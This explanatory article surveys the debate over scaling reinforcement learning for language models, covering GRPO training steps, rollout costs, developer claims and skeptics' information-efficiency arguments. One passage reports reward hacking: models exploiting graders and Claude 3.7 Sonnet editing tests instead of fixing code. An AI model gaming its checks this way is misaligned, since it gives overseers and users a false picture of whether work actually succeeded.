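# Is reinforcement learning for language models early in its scaling or near its limits? Developers' claims and outside skeptics

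## How reinforcement learning is used to train language models

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a way of training a computer system by trial and error. The system attempts a task, each attempt receives a score, and a training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring attempts more likely. RL is older than language models and was used to train programs that mastered chess and Go. In September 2024, OpenAI released o1, a language model trained with large-scale RL on problems that require long reasoning. Other leading developers followed, and test scores in mathematics and programming rose steeply. Developers have since used more and more computing power for RL, and they disagree with a number of outside analysts about how much further it can improve language models.

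### Pretraining and the base model

A large language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. In pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, a program goes through an enormous body of text. At each position, it adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens.

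The pretraining loss measures performance at this stage. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains it in terms of "surprisal", which is −log₂ p bits if the model gave the true next token a probability of p. A probability of one half gives a surprisal of 1 bit, one eighth gives 3 bits, and certainty gives 0. The loss is the average surprisal over all tokens, so lower is better. Some developers instead report perplexity, which conveys the same information as 2 raised to the power of the loss in bits.

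OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other training methods only harness the intelligence that comes out of pretraining. He also published the perplexity of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, used those figures to calculate that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Because pretraining is also improving, a better model released in 2026 is not necessarily evidence about RL.

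Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently but is an unreliable assistant. Everything done afterward to make it more useful is called post-training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) lists three methods: imitation of example answers, tuning on human preferences, and RL with verifiable rewards. Tuning on human preferences often uses RL too, and predates o1 by years. The dispute is about RL with verifiable rewards, where a program computes the score.

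### One training step on a maths problem

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives an unusually full account of such training. DeepSeek produced the paper's simplest model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by applying RL directly to the base model.

Each parameter update used 32 problems. The current model wrote 16 answers to each problem, picking tokens at random according to its own probabilities so that the answers differed. Each complete attempt, called a rollout, contained reasoning followed by a final answer in a set format, and could run to 32,768 tokens. For a maths problem, a checker gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. A second rule rewarded the correct format. No one graded the reasoning, so a lucky guess earned the same reward as a sound derivation.

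The next step turns rewards into a direction for learning. DeepSeek used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which Li, Wu and Guo (2024), in *DeepSeekMath*, had introduced. It judges each rollout against the others on the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward of rollout i, G is the number of rollouts in the group (16 in this case), and "std" is the standard deviation, which measures how much the group's rewards vary. Suppose 4 of the 16 rollouts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an A of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If only one rollout is right, its A is about +3.9, because a correct rollout counts for more when successes are rare.

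The training program then makes the tokens of positive rollouts more likely and those of negative rollouts less likely, in proportion to A. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that every token in a rollout gets the same value. A pointless detour in a successful rollout therefore becomes more likely along with the decisive step, and this misplaced credit averages out only over many problems. To keep training stable, the program caps how much a single update can gain from shifting a probability and penalizes the model for drifting far from an earlier version. The updated model then starts on new problems.

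DeepSeek repeated this for 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million rollouts. The model's average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning*, Patel and AJ (2025) expected the largest developers to stay with private variants of an older algorithm, PPO, rather than use GRPO. PPO in its standard form trains a second model to predict rewards, but it follows the same cycle of attempting, scoring and adjusting.

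Verifiable rewards require tasks whose answers can be checked. DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of its training problems because their correctness was hard to determine. For reasoning tasks, it avoided using another neural network as the grader because it had seen models learn to exploit such graders. Models can also exploit graders that are ordinary programs, and Patel and AJ describe how Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes edited the tests for a piece of code instead of fixing the code. They also report that developers extend RL to tasks that are harder to verify by having a second language model mark answers against a written rubric, with more volatile results.

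An RL environment consists of the tasks, the tools and the grader. For contest maths, it is little more than a list of problems and an answer key. For software repair, it includes the faulty code, a description of the fault and a set of tests. For computer use, it requires a working browser or virtual machine that must keep running for hours while the model uses it. Slow environments hold back training. DeepSeek did little RL on software engineering because each evaluation took so long, and its model improved little in that area.

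### Why rollouts are expensive

In pretraining, the text already exists, so the hardware can process all the positions in a passage at once. In reinforcement learning, the model has to write each rollout one token at a time. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) identifies this as the bottleneck, because each token depends on the ones before it, however many chips are available. Generation is also slow because the chips must keep fetching the model's parameters from memory. According to *SortedRL* (2026), one round of rollouts for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model typically takes 15 to 20 minutes.

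Estimates of the share of training time spent on rollouts vary with the length of the answers. Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues (2026), in *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, measured 49% on a workload with fairly short answers and 58% on one with longer reasoning, and they cite earlier measurements of 70% to over 90%. These are shares of elapsed time rather than computation, and they include waiting, because in the simplest set-up the whole batch stands idle until its longest rollout finishes. Each update also changes the model, so old rollouts become outdated and the model must generate new ones.

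In *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), a technique that drafts several tokens ahead made generation up to 1.77 times faster with no visible loss of accuracy. The whole training step became only 1.41 times faster because its other parts took as long as before.

In reinforcement learning, a model may generate thousands of tokens of reasoning and receive only a single mark of right or wrong, whereas in pretraining it gets a correction at every token. One of the main skeptical arguments is based on this difference.

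### Why the base model must sometimes succeed

If all 16 rollouts on a problem fail, every reward equals the mean, so every A is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, despite the computation used to generate them. The same happens if all 16 succeed. With a 10% chance of success per attempt, a group of 16 fails entirely about 19% of the time. At 1% the figure is 85%, and at 0.1% it is 98%. RL therefore works on problems that the model gets right sometimes but not always, and developers put considerable effort into finding them. Patel and AJ note that one RL stage for Alibaba's Qwen 3 models used fewer than 4,000 problems, but that choosing problems that were hard enough yet still solvable by the model took substantial extra computation.

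*DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek tried RL early in the project on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. These models showed no meaningful improvement on AIME and became repetitive as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more did improve. Size is probably not the whole explanation, because a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME in the same paper after about 10,000 RL updates, compared with 7.9% for the conventionally tuned version. Pretraining data also seems to matter. DeepSeek attributes part of its success to the large amount of mathematics and code in that data, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for RL to select from.

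Developers can deliberately prepare a model for RL through mid-training, which is next-token training on data that resembles the tasks RL will use. In an early case from 2024, Li and colleagues took a base model for code and continued its pretraining with 120 billion tokens of mathematical text before any RL. This sequence is now a standard plan. For example, *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) proposes mid-training a model on a large collection of experiments about another AI system and then applying RL with verifiable rewards.

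RL also produces data for other stages of training. DeepSeek collected about 600,000 reasoning samples, most of them successful rollouts from a model partway through RL, and used them for further training by imitation. This makes it hard to tell how much RL contributes. Part of an apparent gain from RL may come from the mid-training before it, and part of an apparent improvement in a base model may come from an earlier model's RL.

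### More training or longer thinking

RL scaling means using more computing power for the RL stage, before a model is released. It is easily confused with inference scaling, which means using more for each answer the finished model gives, usually by having it reason at greater length, but also by having it try several times. When DeepSeek had R1-Zero answer each AIME problem 16 times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose from 77.9% to 86.7% without any change to the parameters. A developer pays for RL once but pays for longer reasoning on every query.

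RL also teaches models to reason for longer. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the *Nature* version of the DeepSeek paper, shows that the average response grew steadily longer during training. Longer attempts, with checking and second tries, succeeded more often, so training favored them even though the reward was not based on length. At update 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout to 65,536 tokens, and both accuracy and response length jumped. It is hard to say how much of the jump in accuracy came from training and how much from longer thinking time.

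*How Well Does RL Scale?*, by the philosopher Toby Ord, a leading skeptic, tries to separate two sources of improvement in the first move from base models to reasoning models. In Ord's analysis, RL gave a notable boost at a fixed length of reasoning, but a much larger one came from the newly useful extra length, about 30 times longer in his example. This division helps show who pays for the gains and when. It is less clear that it counts against RL, because RL made the longer reasoning worth paying for. Older models got little from extra thinking. The research group Epoch AI points out that the original GPT-4 showed sharply diminishing returns when users prompted it to reason at length.

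### How to read the curves

Much of the evidence consists of graphs that plot test scores against computing power. Nearly all of them use a logarithmic axis for computing power, so each equal step to the right multiplies it by ten. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, set the pattern with such graphs for both training and thinking time. A straight line on one of these graphs means that each tenfold increase in computing power adds the same number of points to the score, which is called log-linear improvement. The numbers below are invented.

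| Computing power spent on RL | Score on a straight line | Extra computing power per added point | Score on an S-shaped curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | – | 21 |
| 10 | 35 | 0.6 | 34 |
| 100 | 50 | 6 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 65 | 60 | 66 |
| 10,000 | 80 | 600 | 79 |
| 100,000 | 95 | 6,000 | 88 |
| 1,000,000 | 110 (impossible) | – | 93 |

The first two columns show steady progress of 15 points for every tenfold increase. They also show that progress is getting much more expensive, since each point costs ten times as much as a point in the row before. Which of these matters more depends on how many further tenfold increases a developer can afford, which the graph doesn't show.

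Scores cannot keep rising in a straight line on a test that stops at 100. The last column follows an S-shaped curve, which starts slowly, climbs, and levels off. Over the first five rows, a ten-thousandfold range, it stays within two points of the straight line, too close to tell apart given the ordinary noise of testing. Ord presumes that the straight stretch in OpenAI's graphs is the middle of such a curve. That is likely right, but it doesn't show where the curve starts to flatten. A curve that flattens at 97% has probably reached the limit of what the test can measure, while one that flattens at 60% may have reached the limit of the method.

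The RL stage may be early in its useful growth, with many more tenfold increases ahead that developers can afford and that will each bring a real gain. Or it may be near its limits, with the cheap increases already made and the next ones too expensive, or of too little benefit, to be worth making.

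## What developers have claimed and what skeptics dispute

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known claim that RL is early in its scaling. He and researchers at OpenAI have since made other claims about RL that people often confuse with it. Together, there are four claims: spending on RL is small and can grow, scores keep rising as spending grows, the gains extend beyond the tasks used in training, and there is no sign yet of a limit. Evidence for one claim is often irrelevant to the others, and most skeptics dispute only one or two of them.

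### Is spending still small?

In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei argued that the United States should keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China. DeepSeek had released R1 the week before, and he wanted to explain how a Chinese company had more or less replicated OpenAI's o1, probably at a very low cost. He said this type of RL was new. "We are still very early on the scaling curve", he wrote, and spending on the RL stage was "small for all players". Raising it from $100,000 to $1 million was enough for "huge gains". He concluded that any company with a strong base model could produce a good reasoning model, but only for a while, because developers were already working to raise RL spending to hundreds of millions and then billions of dollars.

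Amodei was describing a temporary state. Only three tenfold increases separate $1 million from $1 billion, and a fourth would cost $10 billion. The essay gives no curve for RL, but it illustrates AI training in general with a $1 million model that solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model that solves 40% and a $100 million model that solves 60%. If RL follows the same log-linear pattern, in which each equal gain takes ten times the spending, further gains will soon become expensive.

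A few months later, in a talk that Sequoia Capital released on 8 May 2025 as *9 Years to AGI?*, Dan Roberts of OpenAI presented a plan for RL to take up most of the computing power used in training. Patel and AJ reprinted one of his slides in June under the caption "Where the labs want to go". They agreed with Amodei that spending on RL was still "generally small", especially next to pretraining, and asked what stood in the way of RL catching up. Roberts's talk supports the claim about spending but none of the other three, because a plan to spend more is little evidence of what the spending will achieve.

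By 2026, it was harder to call the computing power used for RL small. In January, SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* described the leading developers as "laser focused on scaling compute for RL". In February, Kantrowitz (2026) reported in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* that Scale AI, which helps DeepMind, Meta and Apple train their models, was now working mostly on RL. That reflects demand for RL tasks and data, though, which can change much faster than the customers' use of chips. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that companies use more computing power for RL than for pretraining, but according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he was going by "what people say on Twitter".

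"The industry has significantly scaled up the RL stage," Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, said in a May 2026 interview (The Transcript Desk, *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*). He compared the roughly 50,000 examples in Alpaca, an academic model he had worked on, with the nearly one million data points he thought developers such as DeepSeek now used for RL. The comparison is loose, because Alpaca learned by imitating example answers, while each RL problem takes many attempts by the model. It probably understates the growth in computing power.

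Even as RL's share of training rises, RL could still have a good deal of room to grow in absolute terms, because total training runs may be modest. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models released that year had each taken less than 10²⁶ FLOP (arithmetic operations) to train, and many of them far less. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports that he was correcting people who assumed much larger runs. The figure is for a whole run, and McCandlish did not say how much of it was RL.

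### Do scores keep rising?

OpenAI (2025) made its main public claim about RL scaling on 16 April 2025, when it announced the reasoning model o3. It wrote that large-scale RL shows the same "more compute = better performance" trend as pretraining, and that it had added an order of magnitude "in both training compute and inference-time reasoning" and still saw clear gains. OpenAI was reporting on an increase it had already made, and it gave no forecast. Its conclusion that its models keep improving "the more they're allowed to think" is about inference scaling. Because OpenAI reported the combined effect of scaling RL and inference, the announcement doesn't show how much a tenfold increase in training compute would have achieved by itself.

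Amodei went further in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (not the Patel of Patel and AJ), transcribed in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training," Amodei said. Other companies had published results in which scores on maths contests rose log-linearly with the length of RL training. He said Anthropic saw the same pattern in maths and on "a wide variety of RL tasks".

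Patel noted in his question that RL has "no publicly known scaling law." For pretraining, researchers published curves over many orders of magnitude of computing power, and outsiders could check later models against them. Amodei offered no equivalent for RL, so his claim rests largely on data that only Anthropic has.

"The same scaling" could also mean either that the curve has the same log-linear shape or that a tenfold increase in RL helps as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining. The contest results that Amodei mentioned support the first reading, but nothing he said in the interview establishes the second, and much of the dispute is about the second. Ord, for example, accepts that scores rise with RL but argues that they rise too slowly for the price.

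### Do the gains spread?

In January 2025, Amodei wrote that RL greatly improved performance on "select, objectively measurable tasks" such as maths and coding contests, and on reasoning that resembles them. By February 2026, he made a much stronger claim about how far RL generalizes: "We already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't."

He based his expectations on the history of pretraining. OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow body of text, mostly fiction as he remembered it, and it did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and began to handle tasks it had never seen. He said RL had started with maths contests, moved on to code and was now moving to many other tasks, so wider generalization should follow. This was the closest he came in the interview to repeating that RL is early, though his point now concerned the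 variety of tasks rather than the spending. He kept some doubt about work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like CRISPR or writing a novel.

OpenAI's researchers make a weaker claim than Amodei, who says that training on some tasks improves a model at others. They describe a developer training its model on the new kind of work itself. In April 2026, an interviewer asked Pachocki whether models would improve at medicine, law and finance as they had at maths and code. Pachocki expected so, and cited "very encouraging signs regarding our ability to scale RL in these more general domains", as quoted in The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*. Dubois likewise said that OpenAI had applied algorithms built for verifiable rewards to messy real-world work.

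The difference has a large effect on cost. If gains transfer easily to other tasks, a developer needs only enough RL environments to cover a broad sample of tasks, but if they don't, it has to build environments and graders for every kind of work it wants to sell. Ashvin Nair, who moved from OpenAI to the coding company Cursor, considers RL a "peaky" tool that generalizes poorly beyond its training tasks, according to Web Directions' *State of RL/Reasoning: IMO/IOI Gold, OpenAI o3/GPT-5, and Cursor Composer*. In his view, developers must therefore include economically useful work in the training itself. This contradicts Amodei but is compatible with what Pachocki and Dubois describe.

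Dubois takes a middle position on spillover. He thinks a skill carries over to other subjects that require the same way of thinking, so a model that excels in maths contests will probably do well in coding contests too. If he is right, the number of environments a developer needs depends on how many distinct skills there are, which nobody has counted.

### Is any limit in view?

Developers seldom say outright that RL has no limit. Amodei came close in a February 2026 interview, when he said he has believed since 2017 that only a few ingredients matter: computing power, plenty of varied data, long training, numerical stability and an objective that "can scale to the moon". He counts both next-token prediction and the pursuit of rewards as such objectives. He also thinks AI is close to what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center", and put the chance of reaching that point within ten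 years at 90%, although the interview's title could be misread as a forecast that progress is about to run out.

Pachocki was more guarded. Asked whether the best path was to keep scaling pretraining and RL, he replied that this was how OpenAI had made the most progress so far. He said more ideas were needed, though "many improvements will simply come from scale". Dubois himself raised two of the skeptics' complaints, that generating rollouts is "incredibly expensive" and that in a long task the model gets "very little information per token" about whether it is on the right track. He treats these as problems to solve on the way to larger scale.

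Researchers at smaller companies were also fairly optimistic by the autumn. In September 2026, John Schulman of Thinking Machines, Beren Millidge of Zyphra and Charlie O'Neill of Baseten discussed why RL had worked better than most of the industry had expected a year before (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement*). According to a Chinese account of the debate by 张, *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, Millidge added that the gains eventually level off if a developer keeps training the same base model, and that this is why developers train new ones. If he is right, RL on any one base model has a limit, and how far RL can go in the long run depends partly on progress in pretraining.

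The latest sign that Anthropic expects further gains from RL comes from a debate about safety. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each limit until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic on 4 December that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL stage. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Anthropic worries that a limit on pretraining would give developers an incentive to get more out of RL. That worry makes sense only if RL can still produce further gains, although Anthropic did not say how large they might be.

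At the end of 2026, developers therefore claim that RL still has useful room to grow, which is a weaker claim than Amodei's in January 2025. In their 2026 statements, Amodei, Pachocki and Dubois discuss continued gains and new kinds of tasks, but do not repeat the claim that spending is small.

### Skeptics who expect a slowdown

Some skeptics, most prominently Ord, accept that RL works but think it will soon become too expensive to scale. His paper *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* attributes the impressive gains of the first year to "starting from a very low base" and says that further increases on that scale "will soon be impractical". Most later gains would then have to come from inference scaling. His argument depends on an estimate, taken from OpenAI's published graphs, of how little each increase in RL adds. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* replies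 that the estimate rests on few data points and that better algorithms can improve the returns.

Josh You, a researcher at Epoch AI, argued in 2025 that a developer's total computing power limits how long RL can keep growing quickly. A developer can multiply RL computing power by ten every few months while RL is a small part of training. Once RL uses about as much computing power as the rest of training, it can grow only about as fast as the developer's total, which takes far longer to increase tenfold. This argument does not require RL to be inefficient, and it would hold even if Amodei were right about everything else.

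Sutskever expects scale to matter less for a different reason. He describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and expects an age of research to follow. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, he thinks models at a hundred times the scale would be better but not transformed. He was talking about AI models in general, so his forecast applies only indirectly to RL.

### Skeptics who think the method is wrong

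Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has called RL a terrible way to learn, while adding that earlier methods were worse. He objects that RL uses a single final result as feedback on everything the model did in a long attempt. More computing power allows more attempts but does not fix this defect.

Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why companies are building RL environments to teach models how to use Slack or a particular piece of software if models are becoming able to learn on the fly. He suspects that models lack an ability central to human learning. He still thinks the field is making progress toward human-level AI, so his doubts are mainly about this approach.

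The most radical critic is Richard Sutton, who helped found the field of reinforcement learning. He objects to how developers apply RL to language models, not to RL itself. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he and Javed, his former student, argue that an AI agent should keep learning from its own experience for as long as it operates, because the world is too complex for any simulation to prepare it fully. Sutton thinks language models amount to about a quarter of intelligence. Amodei regards his own belief in scale as basically the same as the one in Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", but the two men draw opposite conclusions about language models.

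Yang Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University argued in 2025 that RL mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions that its base model could already reach if given enough tries. Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic maintained in May 2025 that RL can teach new knowledge, given enough computing power and a clean signal. They cited DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, which went beyond human play, according to the summary in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?* (2025). Dubois conceded that all abilities might in some sense be latent after pretraining and said it is hard to establish scientifically whether they are. For him, it is enough that models now check their own answers and try again, which he counts as a new ability in practice.

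O'Neill's remarks in the September 2026 debate partly support the critics. According to 张, O'Neill said that RL changes a model's parameters very little, so the model keeps its general abilities but cannot take in much new knowledge. This limit may matter less than it seems, since a model can improve a great deal by making better use of what it already knows.

Karpathy, Sutskever and Nair, who are among the skeptics, all worked at OpenAI. SemiAnalysis, an outside research firm, sides with the developers and attributes 18 months of improvement in OpenAI's models entirely to post-training and more RL.

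### Which claims conflict

| Developers' claim | Skeptics' claim | Can both be true? |
|---|---|---|
| RL spending is small and can grow. | Further tenfold increases will soon cost too much. | Yes, at different dates. Spending that was small in early 2025 can approach the budget's limit a few years later. |
| Scores rise steadily with each tenfold increase in RL. | RL gives poor returns. | Yes. A straight line on a logarithmic axis can have a very shallow slope. |
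| RL continues to improve new models. | RL levels off on any one base model. | Yes, as long as developers keep producing better base models. |
| Developers can extend RL to new kinds of work. | RL helps little outside its training tasks. | Yes, but developers must then pay for each extension. |
| RL on checkable tasks substantially improves other tasks. | RL helps little outside its training tasks. | No. Experiments could show which is closer to the truth. |
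| RL teaches a model new abilities. | RL only brings out what the base model could already do. | No, if both sides use the same definition of "new". |
| Scaling pretraining and RL can lead to human-level AI. | Models trained this way lack something essential to learning. | No. Steadily rising test scores would not settle this. |

The second row causes the most confusion, because people often take "early" to mean "promising". Suppose a developer has spent $1 million on RL and could afford $1 billion. It has spent 0.1% of what it could, so by that measure RL has barely begun. But if each tenfold increase in spending adds 3 points to a test score, the remaining $999 million will buy 9 points. Amodei's claim about spending and Ord's claim about returns would both be correct, and whether the developer should go ahead would depend on how much 9 points are worth to its customers.

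Progress can also remain quick when spending is close to its limit. In his 2025 essay, Amodei describes "compute multipliers", improvements in method or hardware that let a developer reach the same score for less money. He guessed that better methods alone were cutting the cost of AI training in general by a factor of about four each year. If RL improved at that rate, a developer with a fixed budget would gain the equivalent of a tenfold increase in spending about every 20 months.

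## How much a model can learn from one reward

How much an RL budget can improve a model depends partly on how much the model learns from each rollout. The best-known attempt to estimate this is Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AIGI, September 2025). Ord compares pretraining and RL by their information efficiency, the number of bits of feedback a model gets per unit of computing power. He estimates that RL is 1,000 to 1,000,000 times less efficient than pretraining by this measure.

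### Feedback per token

In pretraining, each token gives the model as many bits of feedback as its surprisal. A model that assigns equal probability to 100,000 possible tokens gets log₂ 100,000, or about 16.6 bits. Ord uses 16 bits as an upper bound, which applies only at the very start. Once the model has learned how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits. Ord estimates about 3 bits for most of pretraining, because the preceding text makes the next token fairly predictable.

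Even 3 may be too high. In Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, John Schulman puts the typical loss on language-model training data at around 1 bit per token. Some of that is noise that no model could learn to predict, such as a stranger's favourite colour.

In RL with a right-or-wrong reward, the model gets at most 1 bit of information per rollout, and only at the end. Ord notes that DeepSeek's R1 used about 12,000 tokens on each AIME problem and its May 2025 successor about 23,000, so he takes 10,000 as a reasonable minimum for long reasoning. That gives at most 0.0001 bits per token. The figure is lower for AI agents. The evaluation group METR let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens, counting input and output, on each task in one of its test suites. Ord guesses that about 1 million of these were output. Training on such tasks would yield less than 1 bit per million tokens generated.

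Ord checked his figure for pretraining against the size of GPT-4. He assumed that the model has about 10¹² parameters, which take up roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits, and that it was trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That makes 3 bits of storage per token, which matches his estimate. But the match is probably a coincidence, because a network cannot fill all of its storage with knowledge. Schulman cites experiments in which networks stored about 2 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 could have kept only 0.2 bits per training token. This is a fifteenth of Ord's figure but still 2,000 times the per-token maximum for a 10,000-token rollout.

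Token counts only approximate computing power, but the error is small next to a factor of thousands. Learning from a token takes about three times as many operations as generating it, so a pretraining token takes 3 units of computation and an RL token, which the model has to generate first, takes 4. Generation also uses the chips less efficiently, so the gap in time and money is larger than the gap in operations.

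### The effect of the success rate

In November 2025, Dwarkesh Patel added a second factor to Ord's argument:

$$\frac{\text{bits}}{\text{FLOP}} = \frac{\text{samples}}{\text{FLOP}} \times \frac{\text{bits}}{\text{sample}}$$

A sample is one token in pretraining and one whole rollout in RL. Ord's point about long rollouts concerns samples per FLOP. Patel pointed out that bits per sample can be low as well, because a right-or-wrong reward carries a full bit only if the outcome was a toss-up. If the model succeeds with probability p, the average information in the reward is its entropy:

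$$H(p) = -p \log_2 p - (1-p) \log_2 (1-p)$$

If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, a success gives about 10 bits of information because it is so unlikely, but for the same reason it adds only 0.010 bits to the average. A failure is almost certain, so it gives only 0.0014 bits. The total is about 0.011 bits per rollout. At a success rate of 50%, either result gives exactly 1 bit.

The table applies the formula to rollouts of 10,000 tokens. The last three columns show how many times more information pretraining provides per token, depending on the figure used for pretraining.

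| Success rate | Bits per rollout | Bits per token | Ratio if pretraining gives 1 bit | Ratio at 3 bits | Ratio at 16 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 0.0000011 | 880,000 | 2.6 million | 14 million |
| 1% | 0.081 | 0.0000081 | 120,000 | 370,000 | 2 million |
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.000047 | 21,000 | 64,000 | 340,000 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.0001 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 160,000 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.000047 | 21,000 | 64,000 | 340,000 |
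| 99% | 0.081 | 0.0000081 | 120,000 | 370,000 | 2 million |

The table includes the 16-bit column only because that number is often quoted. That column compares RL on a capable model with the start of pretraining, when the model's weights are random, so the 1-bit and 3-bit columns give fairer comparisons.

Patel thinks the low success rates matter most. He assumes, by analogy with pretraining, that each tenfold improvement in the success rate takes about the same amount of computing power. Going from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 then takes four stretches of training that use equal computing power, and RL provides very little information in most of them. His example is a model completing "The sky is". In pretraining, the text immediately supplies the right word, "blue", even if the model gave it a tiny probability. With RL, the model would guess one word, be marked wrong, and try another, perhaps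 100,000 times.

This is a convincing argument against teaching a model language by RL alone, which no leading developer is trying to do. It is weaker against RL as developers practise it, with a capable base model and problems of suitable difficulty. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 10% multiplies the information per rollout by about 41, and between 10% and 90% each rollout provides about half the maximum or more. Choosing suitable problems therefore removes most of the loss that Patel describes, but not the loss from long rollouts. It also doesn't help a developer who wants a model to be right 99.9% of the time instead of 99%, since nearly every rollout then confirms what the model could already do. Ord raises this problem in a footnote, and it could matter a good deal for commercial use.

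The numbers in the table are upper limits, and repeated attempts at one problem can provide much less information. Suppose 16 rollouts on a maths problem all end in the same answer. The 16 rewards then show only whether that answer is right, which is at most 1 bit in total. If all 16 answers differ, the rewards show which one is right or that none is. That makes 17 possibilities, or at most about 4.1 bits.

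### Why a large update can carry so little

An RL update changes billions of parameters, so it may seem odd that it carries only one bit. Thinking Machines gives a short proof for the standard type of algorithm, known as policy gradient, which includes GRPO. For each rollout, the update G is a product:

$$G = S \times A$$

S is the direction in which the parameters would have to move to make that rollout more likely. It is a list of billions of numbers, but the training program can compute it from the model and the rollout without knowing the reward. Only A, the single number that says how much better than average the rollout was, depends on the reward. If R is the unknown rule by which the grader gives rewards, then the information that the update contains about R cannot exceed the information in A:

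$$I(G; R) \leq H(A)$$

Multiplying a long list by one number does not add information about the task. If A can take only two values, its entropy H(A) is at most 1 bit, regardless of the model's size.

The proof covers only what the model learns from rewards through this kind of update. An agent's rollout may also contain error messages, web pages and program output, which carry information about the world. Schulman notes that other algorithms could train a model to predict these observations, and that the model might then learn much more from each rollout. He describes the one-bit limit as a property of policy gradient methods, not of RL in general.

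### Large gains from few bits

A language model's gains in ability are not proportional to the bits it receives in training. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero on about 5.3 million rollouts, so the rewards carried at most 5.3 million bits, or roughly 0.7 megabytes. At 1 bit per token, 5.3 million tokens of pretraining text, the length of a few dozen novels, carry the same amount. DeepSeek had already pretrained the model on almost 3 million times that much text. RL still raised its accuracy on AIME fivefold, far more than would be expected from a few dozen more novels.

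Beren Millidge, who had at first agreed with Ord, proposed an explanation in July 2026. He was puzzled that RL often produces large gains within hundreds or thousands of updates, and sometimes within ten. Ten updates of the size DeepSeek used involve 5,120 rollouts and therefore at most 640 bytes of reward information. (They are not necessarily cheap. At 10,000 tokens per rollout, they also involve about 51 million tokens.)

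Millidge answers that pretraining gives the model many bits about how to predict every token, but most of them have nothing to do with whether it will complete a particular task. The few bits in RL all concern success at the task. In his terms, RL has less signal but a much better signal-to-noise ratio. Pretraining also contains the useful information, but the model has to pick it out from everything else it is learning at the same time.

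Patel had conceded part of this, writing that pretraining text may include instructions for a task but not the reasoning that would teach a model to correct its own mistakes. Ord also allows that knowing whether a task succeeded is nearly always useful, unlike the exact wording of a hasty online comment. They disagree with Millidge mainly about how far the usefulness of the information in a reward makes up for how little of it there is.

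Millidge also points out that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts token by token works less well than RL in practice, although a simple bit count suggests it should work far better because each token provides feedback. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the model wrote those tokens itself and the only new information is that they led to a correct answer. *Learning from Own Solutions* (2026) explains that verifying a rollout confirms the final result but not the reasoning, which may include detours and mistakes that the model later recovered from. Counted properly, this kind of imitation also yields at most 1 bit per rollout, so a bit count gives no reason to expect it to outperform RL.

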